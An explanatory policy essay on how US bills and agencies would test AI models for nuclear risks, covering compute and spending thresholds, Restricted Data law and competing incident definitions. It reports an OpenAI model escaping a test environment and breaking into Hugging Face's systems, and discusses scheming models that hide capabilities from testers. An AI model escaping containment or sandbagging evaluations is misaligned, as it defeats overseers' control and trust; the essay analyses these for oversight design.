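# Federal oversight of AI systems with nuclear-relevant capabilities, and how the risk is tested

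## Background: AI models, nuclear secrets and the agencies involved

The US government's effort to find out which AI models could contribute to a nuclear incident still consists mostly of bills and voluntary testing. Any oversight programme needs a coverage rule, a legal test that decides which systems or developers it applies to. Most proposals base that rule on the computing power behind a model or on the developer's spending, although the danger depends on what the model can do.

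The amount of computation used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its nuclear capabilities. For example, a hypothetical law requires nuclear testing of every model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the usual threshold in such laws. A developer trains a model with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, about a third of that, on text rich in physics and engineering, and connects it to a search tool and to software for running calculations. When someone with a technical degree uses it, the model answers nuclear questions about as well as a specialist would. Federal testers never examine it because the law does not cover it, but they must fully test a larger model that is good at code and advertising copy and poor at physics.

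### Models, compute and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Some laws define the term more narrowly, based on the amount of compute used in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European AI law, follows those legal thresholds. OpenAI's voluntary safety framework does not depend on them, so the two frameworks can cover different models.

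Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, regardless of how fast they are performed. A cluster of chips that performs 10^19 operations a second reaches 3.6 × 10^25 in about six weeks, and a cluster ten times slower reaches the same total in a little over a year. For an ordinary language model, a rough estimate is six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. The model in the hypothetical case might have 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text, which gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25. A developer can work this out before training begins, which is much of the reason the measure appeals to legislators.

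The count of operations doesn't show how well the developer used them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, separates the two in an example in which three times the compute and a threefold improvement in algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold "effective scaleup". With the efficiency gain alone, 3.6 × 10^25 operations would achieve roughly what 1.08 × 10^26 did before, so a capability that once required slightly more compute than the threshold would require only about a third of the threshold. The threefold figure is an example, not a measurement, but there is little doubt that efficiency is improving. The count also omits whatever a model gains after training from tools or from more time to work on a problem.

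The alternative is to look at capability directly, and here three kinds of test are easy to confuse.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a score. OpenAI ran 222 multiple-choice questions on nuclear engineering for its *Deep research* system card (2025), a safety report on a tool that browses the web and writes research reports. The score on such a set measures how often the model picks the right answer, not whether a person with a hostile purpose would get any further with the model's help. It can also be too high, since a model that browses may find the answers online, a problem OpenAI calls contamination.

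A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, as distinct from what it usually does. It may include benchmarks, but it starts from a harmful goal and tests how far the system could help someone towards it. The extra progress a person makes with the system, compared with other available tools, is called uplift. Testers have to work to bring out the most the system can do, a process called elicitation. OpenAI's methods for its deep research model included extra training, careful prompting and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The company still treats the results as a lower bound, because a user may later find a better method. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* also says that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous level of capability, which is in some tension with treating results as a lower bound. A model's poor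 performance is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried about as hard as a determined user would.

A test of safeguards instead measures whether the protections around a model stop it from giving help it is able to give. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports what share of a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts written to get round the model's training to refuse, the model refused. The prompts concerned biology, violence and cybersecurity, and a high refusal rate on them would not show how much the model knows about those subjects.

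Anthropic shows the difference more plainly in its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of the same model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The company tests Mythos to measure the underlying capability, and Fable, which has additional safeguards, to see what the public will get. In the chemical and biological tests, refusals lowered some scores even with Mythos, so Anthropic took several of them from an earlier version that hadn't been trained to refuse. An overseer who tested only the public version would partly be measuring its willingness to answer. This matters because someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads weights that the developer has published, can remove many of the protections.

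### Three routes to a nuclear incident

AI could contribute to a nuclear incident in at least three ways, and each calls for its own test.

The first route is that a model helps a user obtain a weapon or the material for one. The harm depends on how much the model's explanation adds to what the user could have found or worked out anyway. Most of the discussion AI developers have published concerns this route.

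The second runs through the AI systems that nuclear institutions themselves install. A system might advise officers who have to interpret a missile warning, or help power plant staff diagnose a fault. Even without a hostile user, it could cause harm by making a confident mistake at a bad moment, and a small model with no knowledge of weapons could make such a mistake. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical study of the AI industry's influence on nuclear regulation, reports that AI labs, nuclear providers and licensees have proposed uses for large language models, and that some have deployed them. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on a supercomputer attached to a classified network. They are used there for national security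 research, not for the command of weapons.

The third route is an attack on a command system or a nuclear facility, with AI doing part of the attacker's work. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The company says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding concerns computer systems in general, and OpenAI does not link it to nuclear ones, but a test of nuclear physics questions would not have detected this capability.

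The routes overlap in practice, since an intruder could steal design information or tamper with an AI adviser. Some proposed programmes also combine them. *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a bill that would test for both sensitive nuclear information and deceptive or unpredictable behaviour, which belong to different routes.

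### What a weapon needs besides knowledge

On the first route, knowledge is only one of the obstacles. A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, uranium or plutonium in a form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making it takes industrial facilities and people with practical skill, much of it learned on the job. OpenAI notes in the deep research system card that the material, equipment and facilities are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide.

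As a crude model, suppose success requires material, industry with skilled people, and knowledge, with probabilities m, i and k, so the overall chance is m × i × k. For a small group, let m be 0.001, i be 0.1 and k be 0.2. An AI system that raises k to 0.8 quadruples the chance, from 2 in 100,000 to 8 in 100,000. For a state that already has the plant and the staff, with m and i close to 1, the same rise in k takes the chance from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the three factors are not really independent, because a good enough adviser might also help with procurement or with running a plant. Still, the calculation suggests that the value of technical advice depends heavily on who receives it, and that testing an AI system's knowledge alone cannot establish how much risk the system adds.

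In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Zhang and Henderson recall John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public sources but did not build one. Phillips concluded that the government should put stronger safeguards on the manufacture and use of plutonium.

### Restricted Data and the "born secret" rule

The government still guards this knowledge closely and has a separate legal category for it. According to *Security Classification of Information*, a history of US secrecy law, Congress moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission in 1946, but kept the strict wartime controls on information and named the protected information Restricted Data. The Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) now defines this as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium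 and enriched uranium) and the use of that material to produce energy. Such data stays in the category unless the government declassifies it or otherwise removes it.

Restricted Data is "born secret", meaning that information that fits the definition has that status from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official decides they should be. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) points out that Restricted Data does not have to come from the government. A private company can create it, even by accident. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes the constitutionality of this rule as unresolved.

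In the leading case, from 1979, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had put together from interviews and public material. The government conceded that the science was public, but argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and the court temporarily blocked publication. Language models are good at putting scattered public facts together. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model's output could be Restricted Data even if every fact in it came from the open web, and that a published model's weights might be too, if users can extract the information from them.

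They rate the chance of legal liability in such a case as high. That estimate looks too confident under the Department of Energy's current rules. Under the eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD stands for Restricted Data, and the other two are categories derived from it), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify privately generated information, and only in writing. Officials must also consider whether knowledgeable people already know the information, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt about the need. Yet under the definitions in the same code, new information is presumed classified until the department decides. The text does not make clear how a developer should treat a novel weapons detail in the meantime.

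The boundary between open and secret information is also hard to see from outside. The rules presume that basic science and general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are open, and that detailed weapon designs and the details of critical production steps are secret. As a model gradually improves, its answers will become more detailed, but its developer has no official list of where the boundary lies, because such a list would itself reveal secrets.

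This is why private developers cannot fully judge their own models. To grade an answer about weapons, a tester has to know the right answer, which may be secret. OpenAI wrote in its deep research system card that it believed the tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon, but that it could not properly assess some of the steps because it had used no classified information or Restricted Data. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states outright that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". Anthropic made a similar point in August 2025 when it explained why it had turned to the government, whose nuclear weapons agency tests its Claude models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but none for nuclear weapons. Secrecy is probably only part of the reason the industry emphasizes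 chemical and biological threats, since OpenAI also regards them as having the lowest barriers to entry.

A developer cannot avoid the problem by asking an expert with clearance. The eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data* bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy or classification of suspected secrets in the open literature, because confirmation can do more damage than the original publication. It is less clear whether the rule covers unpublished model output, but a cleared scientist would have good reason to stay silent.

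### The agencies

Most of the people who can lawfully hold the classified information needed to check an AI model's answers to nuclear questions work for the Department of Energy or its contractors. The department decides what counts as Restricted Data and oversees 17 national laboratories, which employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill.

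The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is a semi-autonomous agency within the Department of Energy. It maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile and, under the department's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), responds to accidents involving US nuclear weapons.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, is the government's general AI testing body. Until 2025 it was called the AI Safety Institute. Its expertise is in testing AI models, while NNSA's is in weapons.

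The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so its expertise is most relevant to attacks. President Biden's *Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) directed the Department of Energy to develop the ability to rapidly test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through NNSA and in close coordination with the NSA and the AI Safety Institute.

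The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian uses of nuclear material, including reactors, so it is the natural authority over an AI tool in a commercial plant's control room. It must also ensure that trained reviewers check and classify any Restricted Data that its licensees generate. Zhang and Henderson add that the NRC or the Secretary of Energy could subpoena a developer whose model they suspect of disclosing sensitive nuclear information.

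## What counts as an AI nuclear incident

The *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would give the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) a standing duty to test commercial AI models for nuclear risks. It would also make "AI nuclear incident" the legal term for the harm being tested for. Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced the bill in the House as H.R. 9965 on 27 July 2026. According to the official record, its purpose is to direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program.

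Researchers at the national laboratories would test each model for dangerous outputs and deceptive behaviour, and try to get past its safeguards. The programme would also help develop containment protocols, mitigation strategies and technical standards. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, developers would have to provide secure access and technical information, and the bill would protect their trade secrets. Within a year, the Department of Energy would report to Congress on the trends, capabilities and risks it had observed, and recommend whether further legislation is needed. It would update the report every year until the programme ended after seven years.

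The two sponsors' offices describe the bill differently. Jacobs calls its provisions "common-sense guardrails". Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that an outside look at what a model can do is "not putting guardrails on it", and that any discussion of guardrails would come later. Caprio's description seems more accurate, since nothing in the sponsors' account lets the department stop a release. The definition of an incident therefore matters somewhat less, because no company would be punished for causing one. But it would still determine what the testers look for, and so what evidence Congress has when it considers stricter rules.

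The bill has made little progress. ExchangeMonitor's *Bill to direct NNSA to establish AI program reaches House committee* (2026) reported that it was before the House Science, Space and Technology Committee in July, and AIP's (2026) tracker for the *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* lists no action beyond its introduction. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

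Much of the ATOMIC Act's design appears to come from a broader Senate bill, S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It too would create a seven-year testing programme in the Department of Energy, with almost the same name. The Senate bill is tougher because it would bar developers from deploying their systems unless they take part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. It also defines several terms that the newer bill uses, which helps in interpreting them.

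### The five heads of the definition

According to Deseret News, the ATOMIC Act's definition covers technical help towards a weapon or nuclear material; the generation of Restricted Data; loss of control of weapons, material or facilities; hostile access to a system; and scheming. The first two are outputs, the next two are events and the last is a tendency, so they require different kinds of evidence.

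**Technical help.** The definition covers information, instructions or assistance likely to help someone who unlawfully develops, acquires or uses a nuclear weapon or nuclear material. The evidence would be a transcript and a judgement about what the reader could do with it. The summary mentions no comparison with what the reader could have found elsewhere, so a model could meet this description without providing any uplift. The word "unlawfully" makes the definition depend on the user too. The same explanation of enrichment might help a smuggler or a student, and since tests have no real user, testers have to imagine one. Anthropic worries about the opposite error, that its own nuclear filter might refuse legitimate engineering coursework if it were too cautious.

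The expertise needed to recognize such help depends on the kind of help. Grading a detailed weapon design takes classified knowledge, but an export-control officer or customs investigator could probably judge a plan to acquire material by deceiving a supplier. NNSA might need to bring in such people.

A model's output can also be an incident because of its legal status as **Restricted Data**, even if no one misuses or reads it. The evidence would be the output and an official's decision that it falls in this category. A laboratory scientist who suspects that a commercial model's answer is Restricted Data can only report it upwards, because the decision belongs to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy.

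Taken literally, this heading also covers some legitimate work. If a weapons scientist at Los Alamos asks a model on the laboratory's classified network for help with a calculation, the answer may well be Restricted Data, lawfully generated and correctly stored. A workable definition would need an exception for authorized use. An answer's status could also, in principle, change between annual reports, because the U.S. Code provides for restoring some information to the Restricted Data category when that is in the interest of national security.

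**Loss of control.** This is a real-world event in which control of a weapon, a quantity of nuclear material or a facility is lost. Evidence would come from inventories, plant logs and inspections, and the operators, the military or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would be best placed to notice. They might not know that an AI system had contributed, and its developer might not know that anything had gone wrong at the plant, so someone would have to combine information from both to recognize the AI system's role.

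S. 2938 uses a similar phrase, "loss-of-control scenario," to mean loss of control over the AI system itself. This includes a system that deviates from its operators' rules or operates beyond the scope they intended. An incident at OpenAI, disclosed in July 2026, illustrates the difference. CFO Dive reports that OpenAI's models escaped a closed testing environment, reached the internet and exploited a vulnerability to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident fits the Senate bill's description but not the ATOMIC Act's, because it involved no weapon, material or nuclear facility. The same abilities could still matter a great deal if a model used them against a power plant's network.

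Congress would also learn little by waiting for such events. If the chance of an AI-related loss of control at a nuclear facility were 5 per cent a year, an illustrative figure that would surely be alarming, there would still be about a 70 per cent chance (0.95^7) of seeing no such event in the programme's seven years. The programme would have to rely on simulations, which show what a system does in an artificial setting but not how often such a situation would arise in practice.

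**Hostile access.** The definition covers cases where a foreign terrorist organization or foreign adversary gains unauthorized access to "such a system", manipulates it or interferes with it. "System" here could mean the AI or the nuclear installation. If it means the AI, a foreign intelligence service that stole a model's weights might cause an AI nuclear incident without ever asking the model about nuclear matters. If it means the installation, an intrusion might count even if no AI was involved. The first reading seems more natural in a bill about evaluating AI models, but the phrase should be clarified either way.

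The evidence would be access logs and an attribution of the attack, so developers' security teams and the intelligence agencies would be better judges than nuclear scientists. Attribution matters because only certain attackers count. S. 2938 defines a foreign adversary as one listed in federal regulations, and a foreign terrorist organization as one designated by the Secretary of State. If the ATOMIC Act follows those definitions, the same break-in by a domestic extremist or an ordinary criminal gang would not count in this category.

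The Senate bill defines **scheming** as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators, including by hiding its true capabilities and objectives or trying to subvert oversight. The ATOMIC Act covers only scheming that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles. A single false answer would be weak evidence of scheming, since models also make mistakes. Testers would want a pattern, such as a model that generally answers physics questions correctly but fails them when the context suggests a nuclear evaluation. Specialists in AI behaviour are more likely to spot this than weapons designers are. Scheming also affects tests for the other categories, because a model that hides its capabilities can appear less able to give technical help than it is.

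A single figure for "the likelihood of an AI nuclear incident" would therefore mean very little. A red team might obtain Restricted Data twice in 10,000 attempts, but it makes no sense to add that rate to the annual chance of a stolen model or a lost facility. The reports to Congress would be more useful if they covered the five separately.

### Two broader definitions

S. 2938 has no separate nuclear category. It defines an "adverse AI incident" as one that involves a loss-of-control scenario, a risk of weaponization by an adversary, a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, or scheming. An attempt at any of these also counts. Some are harms and others only risks of harm, and most have no minimum size. For example, a model that ignores an operator's formatting rule has, strictly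 speaking, deviated from "rules established by human designers or operators". The definition may be deliberately broad because the bill is meant to gather evidence, but testers would have to choose their own priorities, and these might not include nuclear risk.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte, is much more demanding. It defines its central term, "catastrophic risk", as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; carries out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its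 developer or user.

The bill also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). The last condition prevents a developer from citing a rival's chatbot as proof that the information was already public. The bill excludes lawful activity of the federal government too, which would cover the scientist at Los Alamos.

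A working weapon would easily meet the casualty threshold, so the threshold matters more for the steps that come before one. If a model helps someone steal a small quantity of nuclear material, it has caused an AI nuclear incident under the ATOMIC Act. The FRONTIER Act also requires showing a foreseeable path from the theft to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The two Acts also treat deception differently. The FRONTIER Act's separate list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Excluding evaluations makes sense for a duty to report accidents, because otherwise developers would have to report every test that successfully elicited deception. The ATOMIC Act's programme consists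 largely of such tests, so the same exclusion would remove most of its evidence about scheming.

### When public facts add up to a secret

The three definitions differ most clearly on a case that language models make likely. Suppose a user asks a model a long series of questions about nuclear weapons, and the model draws on ten public documents to give an account that appears in none of them. A government reviewer refers the account to superiors and the Secretary of Energy classifies it, but nobody tries to build anything.

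Under the ATOMIC Act this is an incident because the model generated Restricted Data, and it may also count as technical help. The only real doubt is about timing. On the "born secret" view, the incident happened when the model wrote the answer, but under the department's current rules for private information, the developer could not have known it was an incident until the Secretary decided.

S. 2938 addresses the case less directly. It might count as a risk of weaponization by an adversary if an adversary could plausibly obtain the model's answer. It would count more easily if the developer had trained the model not to discuss weapons, because the model would then have acted contrary to its designers' instructions. But the incident would then be the failure to follow instructions, and a developer that had set no such rule would be in a better position, which seems backwards.

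Whether the FRONTIER Act's exclusion applies depends on what has to be "substantially similar" to public information. The exclusion applies if each fact is compared separately, because all ten are public, but not if the account is compared as a whole, because no public source contains the whole account. Even if the exclusion does not apply, somebody must still show a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties.

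A calculation with made-up numbers suggests why it is better to compare the whole account than each fact separately. Suppose an untrained person has a 70 per cent chance of finding each of the ten facts and recognizing that it matters, and that the chances are independent. The chance of getting all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3 per cent. If a model raises the chance for each fact to 98 per cent, the chance of getting all ten rises to about 82 per cent. Real facts are not independent, but almost all of the difference comes from selection and assembly, which a fact-by-fact exclusion leaves out.

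There is still a good case for some exclusion of this kind, because without one a law could hold a developer responsible for information its model repeated from an encyclopedia. The exclusion is also easier to apply than the Restricted Data test in one respect, because anyone can compare an answer with the open literature without a security clearance. They need one only for the next step, judging whether the answer is correct and therefore dangerous.

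*United States v. Progressive*, the 1979 case over a magazine's hydrogen bomb article, raised the same problem with a journalist instead of a model. The Atomic Energy Act let the government ask for an injunction against someone who was only "about to" break the law, and Judge Warren granted one. Zhang and Henderson point out that he seemed to infer from the danger of the information that the publisher had reason to believe it would be used to injure the United States. If a court reasoned the same way about AI, a developer's published warnings about nuclear misuse could count against the developer. However, the decision does not bind other courts.

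The case ended without a ruling on the main question. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, the government dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* published the article soon afterwards. This sequence is a problem for both kinds of definition. If a model had produced the article, it would probably have fallen under the FRONTIER Act's exclusion as soon as the letter was printed. The letter alone would not have removed the information from the Restricted Data category, so the output might still have counted as an incident under the ATOMIC Act after any newspaper reader could learn the same thing.

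Later cases offer testers little guidance. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that prosecutions for leaking Restricted Data are very rare, partly because a trial may force the government to reveal more of what it wants to protect. For example, prosecutors charged Ben-Ami Kadish in 2008 with espionage rather than with leaking Restricted Data, although the documents he had passed on included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher also expect courts to treat text that a person creates with a language model as that person's protected speech. The ATOMIC Act avoids this free-speech problem as long as it only requires testing, but the problem would return if Congress used a finding of "Restricted Data" to forbid a model's release.

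Scientists faced this difficulty before any law covered it. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of his history of secrecy law, describes how American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission in 1940, on their own initiative. Shortly after one of them held back a paper about plutonium, a group at Berkeley published a related discovery that contained a clue to the same idea, and the British protested. A Soviet expert also noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus were appearing in American journals and concluded that the subject had become secret. A model that freely answers general questions about nuclear physics but refuses to give one particular detail could reveal what is secret in much the same way.

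The ATOMIC Act's broader scope is probably right for a programme that only collects evidence. The testers should record how much of each answer was already public and in what form, so that Congress can see whether the model repeated a source or assembled the answer itself. Zhang and Henderson want government evaluations to give special attention to systems that could reconstruct secrets through autonomous research with tools. They also doubt whether restricting information is still the right approach if an ordinary person can have secrets reconstructed on request, and suggest more emphasis on controls further downstream.

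### A reactor accident with no hostile user

When Jacobs introduced the bill, she said that "no one wants another Three-Mile Island". In that 1979 accident in Pennsylvania, equipment failed, operators misread the state of a commercial reactor, and part of its core melted. It did not involve anyone seeking a weapon, a leak of secrets or a break-in by an adversary, so it is a strange comparison for this definition.

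If an AI system that advises control-room staff makes the same sort of mistake and the staff follow its advice, the only part of the ATOMIC Act's definition that could apply is loss of control of a facility. A partial meltdown is a loss of control in the ordinary sense. But the definition lists facilities alongside weapons and material, so the phrase could also mean loss of custody, as when intruders seize a site, in which case the accident would not count. The broader reading fits Jacobs's remark better. Even so, it would leave out a near miss in which the system gave wrong advice and an operator overruled it, although a safety programme would learn a great deal from such cases.

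S. 2938 covers the accident more easily, as a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure, and it would also cover the near miss. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover neither, because a mistaken diagnosis is not help with a weapon, a cyberattack or a crime, and a system that gives bad advice when asked has not evaded anyone's control. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion, close to the act's threshold for property damage, but cost alone would not make the accident count.

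The institutional fit is poor too, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not NNSA, regulates commercial reactors. The ATOMIC Act also applies only to the largest developers, so a small company's control-room tool could escape testing however an incident is defined. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, starts instead with the sectors where a failure would be most serious. He classes civilian nuclear power as a "security-critical" sector and proposes a legally mandated incident regime for AI systems after deployment. Such a regime could catch mistakes that an AI adviser makes in use, including those no laboratory had thought to test for.

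## Coverage by training compute and spending

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into federal policy in October 2023. Developers had to tell the government about any model whose training compute exceeded it, including how they protected the weights and what their red teams had found. However, the order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by capability, such as the ability to make it much easier for a non-expert to acquire a nuclear weapon. The compute threshold was an interim measure that the Commerce Department was supposed to replace with a better one.

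The order also set a lower figure, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but it set no such figure for nuclear science. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department replaced either number.

Although the order is no longer in effect, S. 2938 and the FRONTIER Act (the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, 2026) use its main threshold in almost the same words. But the two bills may count computing power differently. The FRONTIER Act adds up the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) or other substantial modification. S. 2938 refers only to the computing power used to train the system. If a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 ×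 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the FRONTIER Act would cover the model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Under S. 2938, the developer could argue that only the original run counts, although the more natural reading includes both.

The ATOMIC Act's threshold of 10^26 operations is a total, as it is in S. 2938. Deseret News mistakenly reports it as a rate per second. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster would need about 100 billion of them to reach that rate, and the rule would cover nobody. The 2023 order did have a separate per-second threshold for computing clusters, which may explain the mistake.

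### The spending tests

The ATOMIC Act also has a test based on the developer's spending, but accounts of the bill differ on whether a developer must meet it to be covered. According to Deseret News, a developer would need to have either invested $2 billion in AI over the previous five years or used an enormous amount of compute. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office says the bill applies "only" to the largest developers, those that have invested at least $2 billion, which makes the spending a requirement.

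The second account is more likely to be right, because it comes from a co-sponsor and Deseret News itself reports that the compute figure is part of the definition of "advanced artificial intelligence". The bill may therefore use compute to determine which systems it covers and spending to determine which developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. Both tests would then apply. But neither account quotes the clause that joins the two tests, so this remains uncertain.

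A developer that has spent $3 billion but trains its models with 5 × 10^25 operations is covered if it can meet either the compute test or the spending test, but not if it must meet both. The same is true of a start-up that has spent $500 million, much of it on a single model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

Other proposals combine compute and financial tests differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to shut down their most advanced models. Its financial tests are based on both the company's revenue and the cost of the computing behind each model, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommended a lower compute threshold together with a test of either revenue or research spending.

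| Proposal | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, over three years |
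| ATOMIC Act | More than 10^26 | At least $2 billion in AI development over five years, probably as an added condition |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No count of operations reported | At least $500 million a year in AI revenue, and generally $100 million in computing for the model |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research and development |

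Under the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition, a laboratory that has raised and spent $3 billion but has not yet sold anything does not count as a large developer, however capable its models are. The ATOMIC Act's test avoids this gap because it is based only on investment.

### From parameters to operations

Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per parameter for every token. The model's prediction takes two of these, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the estimate counts only these "active" parameters.

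A model with one trillion active parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text just reaches the threshold:

6 × 10^12 × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

With 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the result is much lower:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The smaller model's developer trained it on more text, perhaps with more physics in it, but the model's training compute is still less than a quarter of the threshold. The formula covers only the original training run, so under the FRONTIER Act a developer would have to add the operations used for later training.

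### The case for counting operations

Regulators use training compute because it is a rough guide to general ability. According to *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cravath, the reasoning is that a model that can do a wider range of tasks is more likely to be capable of something catastrophic. The analysis adds that the link is only indirect.

A rough guide may be good enough if it is available before training begins, as this one is. S. 2938 applies once someone takes "steps to initiate a training run", so the government could have several months' notice before a finished model is ready to test. This would be particularly useful for nuclear evaluations, because few people have both the clearance and the expertise to carry them out.

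The count is also fairly easy to check. Suppose an inspector learns that a developer ran 25,000 chips for 90 days, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second. The run cannot have used more than about 1.9 × 10^26 operations. Chips rarely work at full speed, and at 40 per cent of it the total would be about 7.8 × 10^25. In a borderline case like this one, the inspector would also need the developer's logs, but checking them is still much less work than a classified examination of the model. The count also doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A scheming model might hide its knowledge of physics from testers, but it can't change the number of operations used to train it.

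Most small companies also fall below the threshold. If a chip achieves 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. These figures are illustrative, but they fit one of the few public data points. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, updated his article on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to say that Anthropic had told him the system was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). At the assumed speed and price, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 operations.

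### The models under the threshold

As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), responding to a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI for limits on AI development. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as adding that many of the models used "considerably less", and notes that another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, has since clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER Act's broader way of counting would therefore not change those figures.

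This is the best evidence so far against relying on the threshold, because it comes from a developer with access to the real numbers. Outsiders had mostly guessed too high. The most powerful models could still be above the threshold, and Vladimir Nesov, a commenter who replied to backslashN, guesses that Claude Mythos and Claude Fable are. He also reasons that if the first Fable 5 model took 3 × 10^26 operations, training methods about three times as efficient would let a developer match it with 10^26. If those guesses are right, the threshold might still cover an equally capable successor, but only barely.

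Under S. 2938, the government would have no right to test Claude models trained with less than 10^26 operations. The same would be true under the ATOMIC Act if a developer must meet both of its criteria. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover Anthropic, since one model above the threshold is enough. But the safety framework it requires has to apply only to "each frontier model", so it could exclude Anthropic's models below the threshold.

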